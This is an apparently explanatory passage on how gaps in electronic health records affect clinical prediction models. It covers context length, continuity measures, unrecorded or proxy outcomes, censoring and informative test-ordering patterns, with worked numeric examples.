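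Old history may still be useful despite the small differences. Every model had the patient's age and sex, whatever the window. The researchers had also excluded anyone with an earlier diagnosis of any of the four outcomes, so a previous stroke, probably the most useful old event for predicting another, could not be an input. Anyone using the model in a clinic would need the older records just to know which patients it was meant for.

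### How many events can a model take in?

A foundation model receives a patient's history as a sequence of tokens, the units of its input. In many EHR models, each event, such as a diagnosis or test result, is one token. The context length is the largest number of tokens the model accepts. If the history is longer, developers usually keep only the latest events.

*Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) explains that most earlier EHR models accepted 512 tokens or fewer. These models were mostly transformers, an architecture in which computation grows with the square of the input's length, so 16,000 tokens require about 16 times as much computation as 4,000. A limit of 512 tokens covers almost 13 years for a man with 40 recorded events a year, but less than three days for an intensive care patient with 200 events a day. The limit therefore removes the most history from the sickest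 patients, who tend to have the longest records.

Language models need more tokens because they represent each event as several pieces of text. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports a median of 7.41 tokens per event in one hospital dataset. At that rate, a context of 16,000 tokens holds about 2,160 events.

Wornow and colleagues trained models of four architectures on the records of 2.5 million patients, with context lengths from 512 to about 16,000 tokens, and tested them on 14 prediction tasks. The best was Mamba, an architecture whose computation grows more slowly with context length than a transformer's. At 16,000 tokens, its average AUROC was 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the best earlier model, which accepted 512 tokens. The two models also differ in architecture, so the longer context may not explain the whole gain. Mamba and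 Llama, a transformer, both tended to improve as their contexts grew, but Hyena, another of the four architectures, got sharply worse beyond 4,000 tokens.

Clinicians and billing staff often enter the same chronic diagnosis at visit after visit, and these repeated entries also push older events out of the model's context. Wornow and colleagues divided patients into quarters by how repetitive their records were and compared Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. With a context of 1,000 tokens, Mamba scored 0.0644 for the least repetitive quarter and 0.0790 for the most repetitive. With 16,000 tokens, it scored 0.0605 and 0.0746. The longer context improved the score for every quarter but left the gap almost unchanged. Brier scores also depend on how common the outcome is, so part of the gap may arise because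 patients with repetitive records are sicker.

History length had a much larger effect in *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used a team of language-model agents to predict lung cancer a year before diagnosis. The test included 500 people who developed the disease and 500 who didn't. With only the latest 2,000 tokens, the input covered half a year on average and the AUROC was 0.614. With up to 256,000 tokens, it covered 5.7 years and the AUROC was 0.789. The patients were the same each time, so differences between patients can't explain the improvement.

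History mattered much more here than it did for Hardin and Reps. The disease and the type of model were different, but the choice of comparison group probably also contributed. Zeng and colleagues matched people with and without cancer by sex and ten-year age group, so age could contribute little and the system had to rely on medical history. A longer history also shows how much care someone has had, which may differ between the two groups.

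A model can also accept a long history without using it well. In *Traj-CoA* (2025), which also predicted lung cancer, an ordinary language model improved when its input grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens but got much worse at 64,000. A system that read the record in chunks kept improving up to 160,000 tokens. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that language models made less accurate clinical decisions and used less of the relevant evidence when patients had longer records. That comparison is weaker because patients with long records may also be harder cases.

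Some models lose little from a shorter history. *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) tested a compact way of encoding test results that fits more history into 1,024 tokens. Removing the extra history did not significantly change AUROC on any clinical task. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) limited every model to 512 tokens, and two architectures did better with only the last one or three years of history than with all the history that fit. On one task, however, neither matched a Llama model that used all the history that fit. Developers therefore have to test how much history their own model needs for the disease in question.

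### Measuring care in other systems

Late starts, short windows and context limits mostly remove the oldest history. Care in another system can leave gaps anywhere in the record, including recent weeks, even when a patient visits regularly. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of diabetes patients in Taiwan, measures continuity and completeness separately. A patient has continuous data if every 90-day period contains an encounter or prescription. Completeness is the number of encounters in the hospital's EHR divided by the number in national insurance claims. Someone who sees one specialist at the hospital every three months and gets all other care elsewhere would have continuous but very incomplete data.

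US researchers use "continuity" for what the Taiwanese study calls completeness, and they too measure it against claims. One common measure, the mean proportion of encounters captured (MPEC), averages the outpatient and inpatient shares:

$$\text{MPEC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{O_E}{O_C}+\frac{I_E}{I_C}\right)$$

$O$ and $I$ are the numbers of outpatient and inpatient encounters, and the subscripts $E$ and $C$ show whether they were counted in the EHR or in claims. If the EHR contains 4 of a patient's 10 outpatient visits and 1 of 2 admissions, the shares are 40% and 50%, and the MPEC is their average, 45%.

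Most people have no admissions in a given year, and for them the inpatient share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Counting it as zero would give a patient with 4 of 10 visits captured a score of 20%, as if the hospital had lost admissions that never happened. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, use the Harmonized Encounter Proportion Score (HEPS) to avoid this:

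$$\text{HEPS}=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{O_E}{O_C}+\frac{I_E}{I_C}\right) & \text{if claims show visits and admissions}\\[4pt] \frac{O_E}{O_C} & \text{if they show only visits}\\[4pt] \frac{I_E}{I_C} & \text{if they show only admissions}\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if they show neither}\end{cases}$$

The patient with 4 of 10 visits captured and no admissions now scores 40%. HEPS still weights a single admission as heavily as all of a patient's visits combined. For example, a patient with 9 of 10 visits captured scores 90%, but one admission to another hospital would cut that to 45%.

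To decide how much continuity is enough, researchers compare how common each condition appears in the EHR alone ($P$) and in the EHR linked with claims ($P'$). The usual measure is the standardized difference, which the FDA's drug-safety monitoring program, the Sentinel Initiative (2022), describes as $P-P'$ divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, an absolute value below 0.10 is acceptable. If diabetes appears in 20% of patients in the EHR and 30% in the linked data, the absolute value is 0.23, which is too large.

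This test is lenient for rare conditions. If 2% of patients have had a stroke and the EHR shows only 1%, the standardized difference is 0.08, which passes even though half the strokes are missing. The convention comes from studies that compare patients taking different drugs and aim to balance the groups, but a prediction model needs the right history for each patient.

Lin, Glynn and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-system Care and Recording of Patient Characteristics Critical for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, applied this method to 183,739 patients aged 65 or over in two US provider networks. On average, one EHR system captured 16% to 27% of their encounters. Misclassification of 40 key variables was 11.4 to 17.4 times higher among patients with less than 10% of encounters captured than among those with at least 80%. Standardized differences averaged less than 0.1 only when the system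 captured at least 60% of encounters.

### A lower threshold, and a model to find who meets it

Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with younger patients. They linked EHRs from the OneFlorida+ research network to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. They developed a model with data from 5,462 adults and tested it on another 3,364, then checked the results on 14,567 privately insured adults in Louisiana. The average HEPS was 20% in Florida and 31% in Louisiana.

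In Florida, misclassification fell steeply as continuity rose. The Charlson index, a score for the burden of serious disease, averaged 2.24 points too low in the EHR for patients with a HEPS below 10% and 0.34 points too low for those at 80% or above. Standardized differences for chronic conditions averaged 0.29 in the low group and 0.04 in the high group, and those for drugs averaged 0.32 and 0.08. The differences fell below 0.10 at a HEPS of about 30%, and a similar analysis in Louisiana gave the same threshold.

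Capturing 30% of encounters can be enough, probably because doctors record the same diagnosis at more than one visit. If a patient with diabetes makes ten visits, the EHR captures three of them, and doctors code the diabetes at 60% of visits, the chance that at least one captured visit has the code is $1-0.4^3$, or 94%. A stroke usually causes only one admission, so an EHR that captures 30% of admissions misses about 70% of strokes. The 30% threshold is therefore more reliable for chronic conditions than for one-time events. Lin and colleagues' threshold of 60% may be higher because their patients were older or because they measured continuity differently, so neither threshold is safe to apply to another network without checking.

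About 24% of the Florida patients reached 30%. The paper's counts give about 28% of Black, 25% of white and 17% of Hispanic patients, although its text describes white patients as having the highest share. In Louisiana, Hispanic patients had the highest share, so the ranking depends on the health system and the insurance.

Most hospitals can't calculate HEPS because they have no linked claims, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict from the EHR alone whether a patient's HEPS would reach 30%. The best version had an AUROC of 0.77, and important inputs included the number of outpatient visits and whether the record contained a BMI. The model can't reliably distinguish a patient who gets care elsewhere from a healthy one who gets little care. The team excluded everyone with a HEPS of zero, so it did not test the model on people whose care the EHR had missed completely.

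The model initially missed 60% of Hispanic patients with high continuity, compared with 35% of white patients. Researchers using it to select patients with complete records would have wrongly excluded Hispanic patients much more often than white patients. Lee and colleagues reduced this gap with adversarial debiasing. This method typically trains a second model to guess a patient's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the guesses are good. Afterward, the model missed 46% of Hispanic and 50% of white patients with high continuity.

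Much of the improvement in fairness came from doing worse for white patients. For every 1,000 high-continuity patients in each group, the correction identified 140 more Hispanic patients and 150 fewer white patients. A separate correction for Black and white patients was harder to justify. The original model already missed a smaller share of Black patients (25%) than white patients (35%), and the correction raised these rates to 50% and 53%. A version with fewer inputs did better, lowering the miss rate from 52% to 25% for Hispanic patients and from 35% to 33% for white patients, possibly by accepting more patients with incomplete records.

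### Does low continuity make predictions worse?

*The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette and colleagues, 2023) studied Medicare patients aged 65 or over with cardiovascular conditions. The team used an algorithm to predict each patient's record continuity, then put the top 20% in a high-continuity group and the rest in a low-continuity group. It built separate models for the two groups to predict cardiovascular events (heart attack or stroke), major bleeding and death within a year. It trained the models on 180,950 patients from one Massachusetts network and validated them on 103,061 from another.

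In the validation network, the EHR captured 28% of cardiovascular events in the low-continuity group and 60% in the high-continuity group. The team scored each model twice, first against the outcomes in the EHR and then against outcomes completed with claims data.

| Group and outcome | AUROC, EHR labels | AUROC, labels completed with claims |
|---|---|---|
| Low continuity, cardiovascular events | 0.750 | 0.659 |
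| Low continuity, major bleeding | 0.662 | 0.567 |
| Low continuity, death | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| High continuity, cardiovascular events | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| High continuity, major bleeding | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| High continuity, death | 0.848 | 0.849 |

A hospital without claims data would have only the first column, and would conclude that its model predicted cardiovascular events in the low-continuity group with an AUROC of 0.750, when the more accurate figure was 0.659. Validation at a second hospital would not have exposed the problem, because the model had scored a similar 0.740 in the network where the team trained it.

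Testing on the same incomplete record overstates a model's accuracy because patients who use the hospital often have more of their history and outcomes in its EHR. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 regular patients and 1,000 occasional ones, and 100 people in each group have a stroke in a year. The hospital records 80 of the strokes among regular patients and 20 of those among occasional patients. A model that only distinguishes the two groups, giving every regular patient a higher risk than every occasional one, has an AUROC of 0.66 against the hospital's labels, counting ties as half. Against all 200 strokes, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

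Kar and colleagues conclude that the low-continuity models performed worse mainly because of differences in continuity. The drop from 0.750 to 0.659 is good evidence that missing outcomes distort the test, because the patients and the model stayed the same and only the labels changed. The difference between 0.659 and 0.802 is harder to interpret, because the team tested each model only on patients from its own continuity group.

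Low-continuity patients in the validation network were also about twice as likely as the others to die within a year (9.1% compared with 4.5%). The algorithm that sorted patients into the two groups relied on signs of regular primary care, such as checkups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. People who get such care may be healthier, more mobile or easier to rank by risk for reasons unrelated to missing data. Lin and colleagues found only modest differences in comorbidities between high- and low-continuity patients, which supports Kar and colleagues' reading, but a list of diagnoses can miss differences in severity and frailty.

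The EHR captured most deaths in both groups, and completing the death labels changed AUROC by only 0.001. Yet AUROC was 0.849 for the high-continuity model and 0.743 for the low-continuity model. Missing outcomes can't explain much of that gap. The remaining explanations are missing history, differences between the patients, or both.

Researchers could separate these explanations by starting with high-continuity patients and deleting all encounters with some of their providers. They would train one model on the full histories and another on the reduced ones, then test both on the same patients with complete labels. Any difference in performance would come from the lost history.

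## What happens when the outcome itself goes unrecorded?

A hospital discharges two patients with heart failure. Ten days later, one collapses and an ambulance takes him to a hospital in the next county, while the other recovers at home. The first hospital's records contain no readmission for either man. If the hospital uses those records to train a model to predict readmission within 30 days, both men are labeled 0, meaning not readmitted.

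Nothing in the record marks the first man's readmission as missing, just as nothing marks a missing diagnosis among the inputs. Butzin-Dozier, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference via Electronic Health Records in the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative*, call this a lack of true negatives, meaning that no entry confirms that the second man stayed well.

### Defining observability

Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome occurred and $R$ be 1 if it appears in the record. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a Duke University dissertation, defines observability as

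$$\pi = P(R=1 \mid Y=1)$$

Observability is differential when $\pi$ varies between groups. Yan assumes that every recorded outcome really happened, so a 1 is always correct and a 0 may be wrong. For patients with inputs $X$ in group $G$, it follows that

$$P(R=1 \mid X,G)=\pi(X,G)\,P(Y=1 \mid X,G)$$

When outcomes go unrecorded, a model learns the true risk multiplied by the share of outcomes the record captures. If the true risk is 20% and the record captures 60% of outcomes, the model learns a risk of 12%, however many patients it trains on.

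These outcomes are missing not at random, because only outcomes that happened can go unrecorded. Machine-learning researchers call such data positive and unlabeled.

### From missed readmissions to missed patients

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and 200 readmissions. The record captures 90% of the readmissions in A and 60% in B, so it shows 180 and 120. A model with group as an input will predict an average risk of 18% in A and 12% in B, when the true risk is 20% in both.

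Now suppose that 400 patients in each group have heart failure and a 35% risk of readmission, while the other 600 have a 10% risk. The hospital sends a nurse to visit anyone with a predicted risk above 25%.

| Patients | True risk | Predicted risk in A | Predicted risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With heart failure | 35% | 31.5% | 21% |
| Without heart failure | 10% | 9% | 6% |

All 400 heart failure patients in A get a visit, but none of the 400 in B do, even though they will have 140 readmissions. If the visits prevent a quarter of readmissions among the patients who get them, A will have 165 readmissions in total and B will still have 200, so the hospital will have created a health disparity where there was none. The disparity depends on the threshold, because at 20%, heart failure patients in both groups would get visits.

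The model's predicted totals, 180 and 120, match the hospital's own records exactly, so checking against them would not reveal the error.

Without group as an input, the model would predict a 26.25% risk for everyone with heart failure and 7.5% for everyone else. All 800 heart failure patients would get a visit. The model would still underestimate risk equally in both groups, predicting 150 readmissions in each instead of 200. But it would look worse when checked against the hospital's records, because it would predict fewer readmissions than recorded in A and more than recorded in B.

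### Should a model know which group a patient belongs to?

*Observability and its impact on differential bias for clinical prediction models* (Yan, Pencina and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to study this choice. It defines bias as the true risk minus the predicted risk, and differential bias as the difference in average bias between two groups. In the example above, the model with group as an input has a bias of 2 percentage points in A and 8 in B, so its differential bias is 6 points. Without that input, the bias is 5 points in each group, so the differential bias is zero.

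The simulations have two stages. A patient has an ordinary risk factor $x$ and belongs to group $g$, which is 0 or 1:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=\beta_0+\beta_1 x+\beta_s g$$

$$\text{logit}\,P(R=1 \mid Y=1)=\gamma_0+\gamma_s g$$

The first equation determines who has the outcome, and the second determines which outcomes are recorded. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The team ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting. In each run, it generated 1,000 patients, trained one model with $g$ and one without it on the recorded outcomes, and compared their predictions with the true risks of new patients.

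Including group as a model input reduced differential bias in the simulation where group affected only the outcome and each outcome had an 88% chance of being recorded in both groups. It added differential bias when group affected only the recording. In that case, the record captured nearly every outcome in one group and about 27% in the other. The model that included group was almost perfectly calibrated for the first group, but its predictions were far too low for the second.

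When group affected both the risk of the outcome and how well it was recorded, including group as a model input generally helped if the group with the higher risk also had the better records. It did harm if one group had a much higher risk and much poorer records. The arithmetic in the table shows why the sizes of the two effects matter. It assumes that the groups are alike in all other inputs and that each model fits the recorded outcomes perfectly.

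| True risk in A and B | Observability in A and B | Recorded risk in A and B | Differential bias with group as an input | Differential bias without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 18%, 27% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 20%, 20% | 90%, 60% | 18%, 12% | 6 points | 0 points |
| 20%, 10% | 90%, 60% | 18%, 6% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 20%, 30% | 90%, 80% | 18%, 24% | 4 points | 10 points |
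| 20%, 30% | 90%, 50% | 18%, 15% | 13 points | 10 points |

Under these assumptions, including group in the model reduces differential bias when the recorded difference between groups is in the same direction as the true difference and less than twice as large. In the last row, group B has the higher true risk but the lower recorded risk. This could happen when a sicker group gets much of its care elsewhere.

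Researchers who have only the recorded outcomes can't tell whether group affects the outcome itself or its recording. In the simulations, including group as a predictor reduced the calibration gap between groups from 13 percentage points to almost zero when group affected only the outcome, and from 37 points to almost zero when it affected only the recording. The difference in AUROC between groups didn't change in either case. A developer who relies on these scores will therefore always include group, even when doing so makes the predictions less fair.

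The team found the same problem in real data. It took all discharges from one hospital in 2018 and 2019 and predicted 30-day readmission from age, length of stay, admission source and five other conditions. It then added an input for whether the patient lived in the hospital's county. AUROC rose only from 0.638 to 0.642 for local patients and stayed at 0.685 for the rest. The calibration gap between local and other patients fell from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points, which would seem a reason to keep the new input.

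Yan and colleagues argue that distance from the hospital should stay out of the model because it affects where patients go when they fall ill again, not whether they fall ill. They assume this without testing it. Patients who travel a long way to a large hospital may well be sicker than those who live nearby, in which case distance would affect both the outcome and whether it is recorded. The example is good evidence that scores on recorded data can't settle whether to include distance, but it gives only weak support for leaving it out.

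### Estimating observability from other people's claims

Studies of continuity measure what an EHR misses by linking it to claims for the same patients, which most hospitals can't do. Yan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the observability of an outcome from an electronic health record*, developed a method that uses claims for different patients. Since every recorded outcome is real, observability is a ratio of two rates:

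$$\pi=\frac{P(R=1)}{P(Y=1)}$$

The hospital can calculate the numerator from its own records. The method estimates the denominator by weighting the stays in the claims data so that they resemble the hospital's. First, a model estimates $e(x)$, the probability that a hospital stay with characteristics $x$ comes from the claims data rather than the EHR. Each stay in the claims then gets a weight of $(1-e(x))/e(x)$. For example, a type of stay that is rare at the hospital, with an $e(x)$ of 80%, gets a weight of 0.25, while one that is common there, with an $e(x)$ of 20%, gets a weight of 4. The weighted readmission rate in the claims estimates the hospital's true rate.

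The team applied this to dialysis patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people but also covers those with kidney failure. They compared 5,564 hospital stays from Duke's EHR with 53,009 from claims across North Carolina, using 270 characteristics to match them. The recorded readmission rate was 25.1% at Duke, while the rate in the claims was 30.5% before weighting and 27.4% after. The estimated observability was therefore 0.251/0.274, or 91.6%.

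| Patients | Recorded rate | Estimated true rate | Estimated observability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% (86.6–98.0%) |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% (91.3–107.9%) |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% (77.4–90.5%) |
| Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 92.6% (90.2–103.5%) |
| White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.9% (68.5–91.8%) |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57.2% (31.2–84.1%) |

The method divides one estimate by another, so some intervals extend above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The figure for Black patients looks like a misprint, since 25.8% divided by 26.8% is 96.3%. The estimate for Hispanic patients is based on only 93 stays, about 14 of which were followed by a recorded readmission.

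Duke captured a larger share of readmissions for Black patients than for white patients, so a model trained on these records would underestimate risk more for white patients. The group with less access to care isn't always the one whose outcomes are missed more often. Duke's overall capture rate is also much higher than the 28% and 60% of cardiovascular events that Kar and colleagues found in an EHR. One likely reason is that Duke runs the only two hospitals in its county.

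The difference between men and women is less certain than its interval suggests. Before weighting, men had the higher readmission rate in the claims, 31.3% compared with 29.7% for women. With those rates, observability would be 79% for men and 86% for women, the reverse of the published result. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the weights. The method requires both sources to measure characteristics in the same way, but they appear to record diagnoses differently. Every patient had kidney failure, yet the category for urinary system diseases appeared in 90.7% of Duke's stays and 56.0% of those in the claims. In the team's simulations, the method worked well even when the two populations were very different, but only if the weights included the characteristics that affected both readmission and which source a patient was in.

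The claims also didn't show who lived near Duke, so the team assumed that local and other patients had the same true readmission rate. It estimated observability at 96.4% for local patients and 87.2% for others. That difference was not statistically significant, and it would be partly an artifact if distant patients have a different true risk.

### Outcomes that nobody diagnosed

Claims include a readmission to another hospital because that hospital billed for it, but they miss any disease that no doctor has found. Applying Yan and colleagues' method to such a disease, with claims treated as complete, could make the hospital's records appear to capture 100% of cases.

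*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* explains that hospitals rarely record a disease directly. In its example, doctors infer the death of heart muscle from test results and other observations. These inferences are sometimes wrong. Ziad Obermeyer, who trained in emergency medicine, told the podcast The Other 80 that emergency departments still miss heart attacks, though doctors learn from their first day not to. Yan notes that heart attacks in women are particularly likely to go undiagnosed. Equipment can add to the problem. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, perform differently in Black and white patients, and dense breast tissue makes cancers harder to see on a mammogram.

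Leaving sex or race out of a model won't necessarily help. Suppose 2,000 women come to an emergency department with nausea and back pain but no chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack, but doctors diagnose only 40. A model trained on their records will estimate the risk for patients with these symptoms at 2% instead of 5%, whether or not sex is an input. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who gets a blood test for heart damage, fewer of these women will be tested. Doctors will diagnose even fewer of their heart attacks, and the next model trained on the hospital's records will estimate an even lower risk.

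Researchers can look for unrecorded outcomes by checking for later events that are hard to miss. Turakhia and colleagues, for example, used strokes to estimate how many people had undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Researchers can also test a random sample of patients, regardless of symptoms. Heart monitors can detect atrial fibrillation that doctors have missed.

### When the label stands in for something else

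An outcome such as "need for extra care" can also go unrecorded because no database has a field for it. Developers then have to train on a proxy, a recorded quantity that they hope tracks the outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known failure of this approach. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program of extra nursing and primary care, and the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for need.

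The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until both groups were equally sick at the cut-off, would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

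Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same inputs but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, the team also tried a label that combined health and cost. On national data, this reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score from 48,772 to 7,758 (84%). Chronic conditions are still an imperfect label, because they are recorded only if a patient sees a doctor. The study's laboratory results and blood pressure readings support the main finding without relying on diagnosis codes, but they too exist only for patients who were tested.

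Researchers now have quicker ways to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used a measure called AEquity to identify the least biased of the same three labels with data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, AEquity can only compare the labels it is given. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the related point that the 2019 algorithm would have passed a conventional validation, because cost is easy to measure and the algorithm predicted it accurately.

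US law has changed too. A 2024 federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids covered health care organizations to discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics. The 2019 algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so this duty would apply to it. But an organization could check every input and still overlook that the label was cost. Organizations had to comply by May 2025. At that time, it was unclear how the government meant to enforce the rule, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. A court later struck down the parts on gender identity, but the US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that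 the rest remains in force.

Spending is still used as a target. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary based on data from 13.1 million people on Medicaid, argues that care programs should focus on patients whose costs are rising, because the costs of the most expensive patients tend to fall anyway. That may be sensible for controlling a budget, but it would miss people who can't get care, because their costs won't rise however ill they are.

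### Follow-up that ends too early

Sometimes the outcome is missing because of right censoring, which means that follow-up ends before the outcome occurs or the prediction horizon is over. Yan found that among deaths in the year after emergency department visits in 2021, 17.3% occurred within 7 days, 31.1% within 30 days and 51.7% within 90 days. A hospital that trained a one-year model after 90 days of follow-up and labeled everyone still alive as a survivor would miss nearly half of the deaths.

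Suppose 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of dying within a year. The hospital has followed 500 of them for the full year and the other 500 for 90 days. Fifty patients in the fully followed half have died, 26 of them in the first 90 days. In the other half, 26 have died so far. There are three ways to estimate the risk:

- Treating everyone else as a survivor gives 76 deaths in 1,000 patients, or 7.6%, which is too low.
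- Dropping the patients who are alive but have only 90 days of follow-up gives 76 deaths in 526 patients, or 14.4%. This is too high, because it keeps the early deaths and removes the people who survived alongside them.
- The Kaplan–Meier method, which can account for patients who enter the data late, can also account for those whose follow-up ends early. Of 1,000 patients, 948 survive the first 90 days, and of the 474 whom the hospital follows for longer, 450 survive the year. Multiplying 948/1,000 by 450/474 gives 90% survival, so the risk is 10%.

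Short follow-up can also change what a model learns to predict. Patients who die within a week of an emergency visit may have different conditions from those who die ten months later, so a model trained on early deaths could rank patients poorly by their risk of dying within a year. Yan's other example is the diagnosis of developmental conditions, such as autism and ADHD, between 18 months and five and a half years of age. Six months of follow-up captured 14.3% of these diagnoses, and two years captured 46.7%. Waiting for the rest would mean training on children born years earlier, when doctors may have diagnosed differently, so some researchers try to learn from partly observed outcomes instead.

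This correction requires the date when follow-up ended, and hospitals often can't tell when a patient has left. Keeping only patients with a later visit, which proves they were still in the area, creates a different error. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and only half of the other 900 come back for any reason, the risk among those who remain is 100 in 550, or 18%, instead of 10%. In a simulation of a treatment study, Butzin-Dozier and colleagues found that this kind of restriction biased the estimated effect. In their real study of antidepressants and long COVID, the restriction gave much the same result as a more careful method, so the size of the error is hard to know in advance.

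Unrecorded moves also cause a hospital to miss more outcomes in groups that move more often. Suppose two groups have a 20% yearly risk, with outcomes spread evenly over the year. If 10% of one group and 30% of the other leave the area, on average halfway through the year, the hospital records 95% and 85% of their outcomes. A model that treats the missed outcomes as if they never happened would learn risks of 19% and 17%.

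## What does the pattern of testing tell a model, and when does it mislead?

A doctor orders a test for a reason, unlike a sensor that measures on a fixed schedule. At 4 am the reason is usually that the patient looks ill, so a blood test ordered at that hour is a bad sign even if the result is normal. Researchers call this "informative missingness", meaning that whether, when and how often staff measure something carries information apart from the measured value. The related term "informed presence" means that patients have data because something prompted a visit or a test.

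The classic study, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients who had visited two Boston hospitals within a year. For 233 of the tests, having had the test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later, whatever the result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were less likely to die, mostly because doctors order tests such as cholesterol at routine checkups.

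White blood cell counts show how strongly the hour of a test can predict survival. Among patients tested at 4 am with a normal count, 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with a high count. This is partly because early morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to be for hospital inpatients, but the hour still predicted survival when the team separated inpatients from everyone else.

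The team then used pairs of consecutive tests to compare timing with results. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and the gap between the two tests. For 174 kinds of test, timing or results improved on a model that had only age, sex and race. For 118 of them, timing predicted better than results.

Each of these models used a single kind of test, which probably makes timing look more useful than it would in a model with other information about how ill a patient is. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) predicted which intensive care patients would die in the next 12 hours. A model using only the number of measurements and the gaps between them had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for one using the measured values and patients' baseline characteristics. Adding the counts and gaps to the second model raised its AUROC to 0.86, but the difference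 was not statistically significant.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using demographics, information available at admission and the first day's charges for whatever clinicians had ordered. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full records. Much of what a full-record model predicts may therefore be what the staff already suspect, although two models can reach the same score using different information.

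### Turning the pattern into inputs

The simplest way to give a model this information is a missingness indicator, a column that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. The result column still needs a number, so developers enter a fixed one, such as the median. For a logistic regression with one test,

$$\text{logit}(p)=\beta_0+\beta_1 x+\beta_2 m$$

where $x$ is the result, or the fixed number if there is none, and $m$ is the indicator. The weight $\beta_2$ applies only to untested patients, so the model can give them whatever risk they had in the training data, even if the fixed number was a poor guess. Developers can also add the time since the last test. A potassium result from two hours ago suggests that someone is watching the patient closely, and one from three weeks ago may no longer be true.

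*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) tested indicators on 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. The task was to predict a bloodstream infection within seven days. Indicators did best, with an average AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling the blanks with the median or the most common value reached 0.776, and predicting each missing value by regression reached 0.768.

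A gain of 0.006 over the crudest alternative is small, though indicators take little computation. The training and test patients came from the same hospital and the same years, 2012 and 2013, so ordering habits were the same in both groups. The study could not show whether the gain would last, and Gao and colleagues warn that it might not.

### When ordering habits change

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, doctors order a lactate test for the 1,000 they are worried about, and 100 of those die. Of the other 9,000, 90 die. A model whose only input is a missingness indicator, which records whether lactate was measured, learns a 10% risk of death for tested patients and 1% for the rest.

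The hospital then starts testing everyone with a fever, which adds 4,000 patients with a 1% risk to the tested group, although nobody's health has changed.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths predicted | 190 | 550 |
| Deaths that occur | 190 | 190 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The model now predicts almost three times as many deaths as occur, and it ranks patients by risk less accurately. Cuts in testing would make it predict too few deaths, which would probably do more harm. If the hospital had instead stopped testing half of the 1,000 patients who caused concern to save money, the model would have given 500 people with a 10% risk a predicted risk of 1%.

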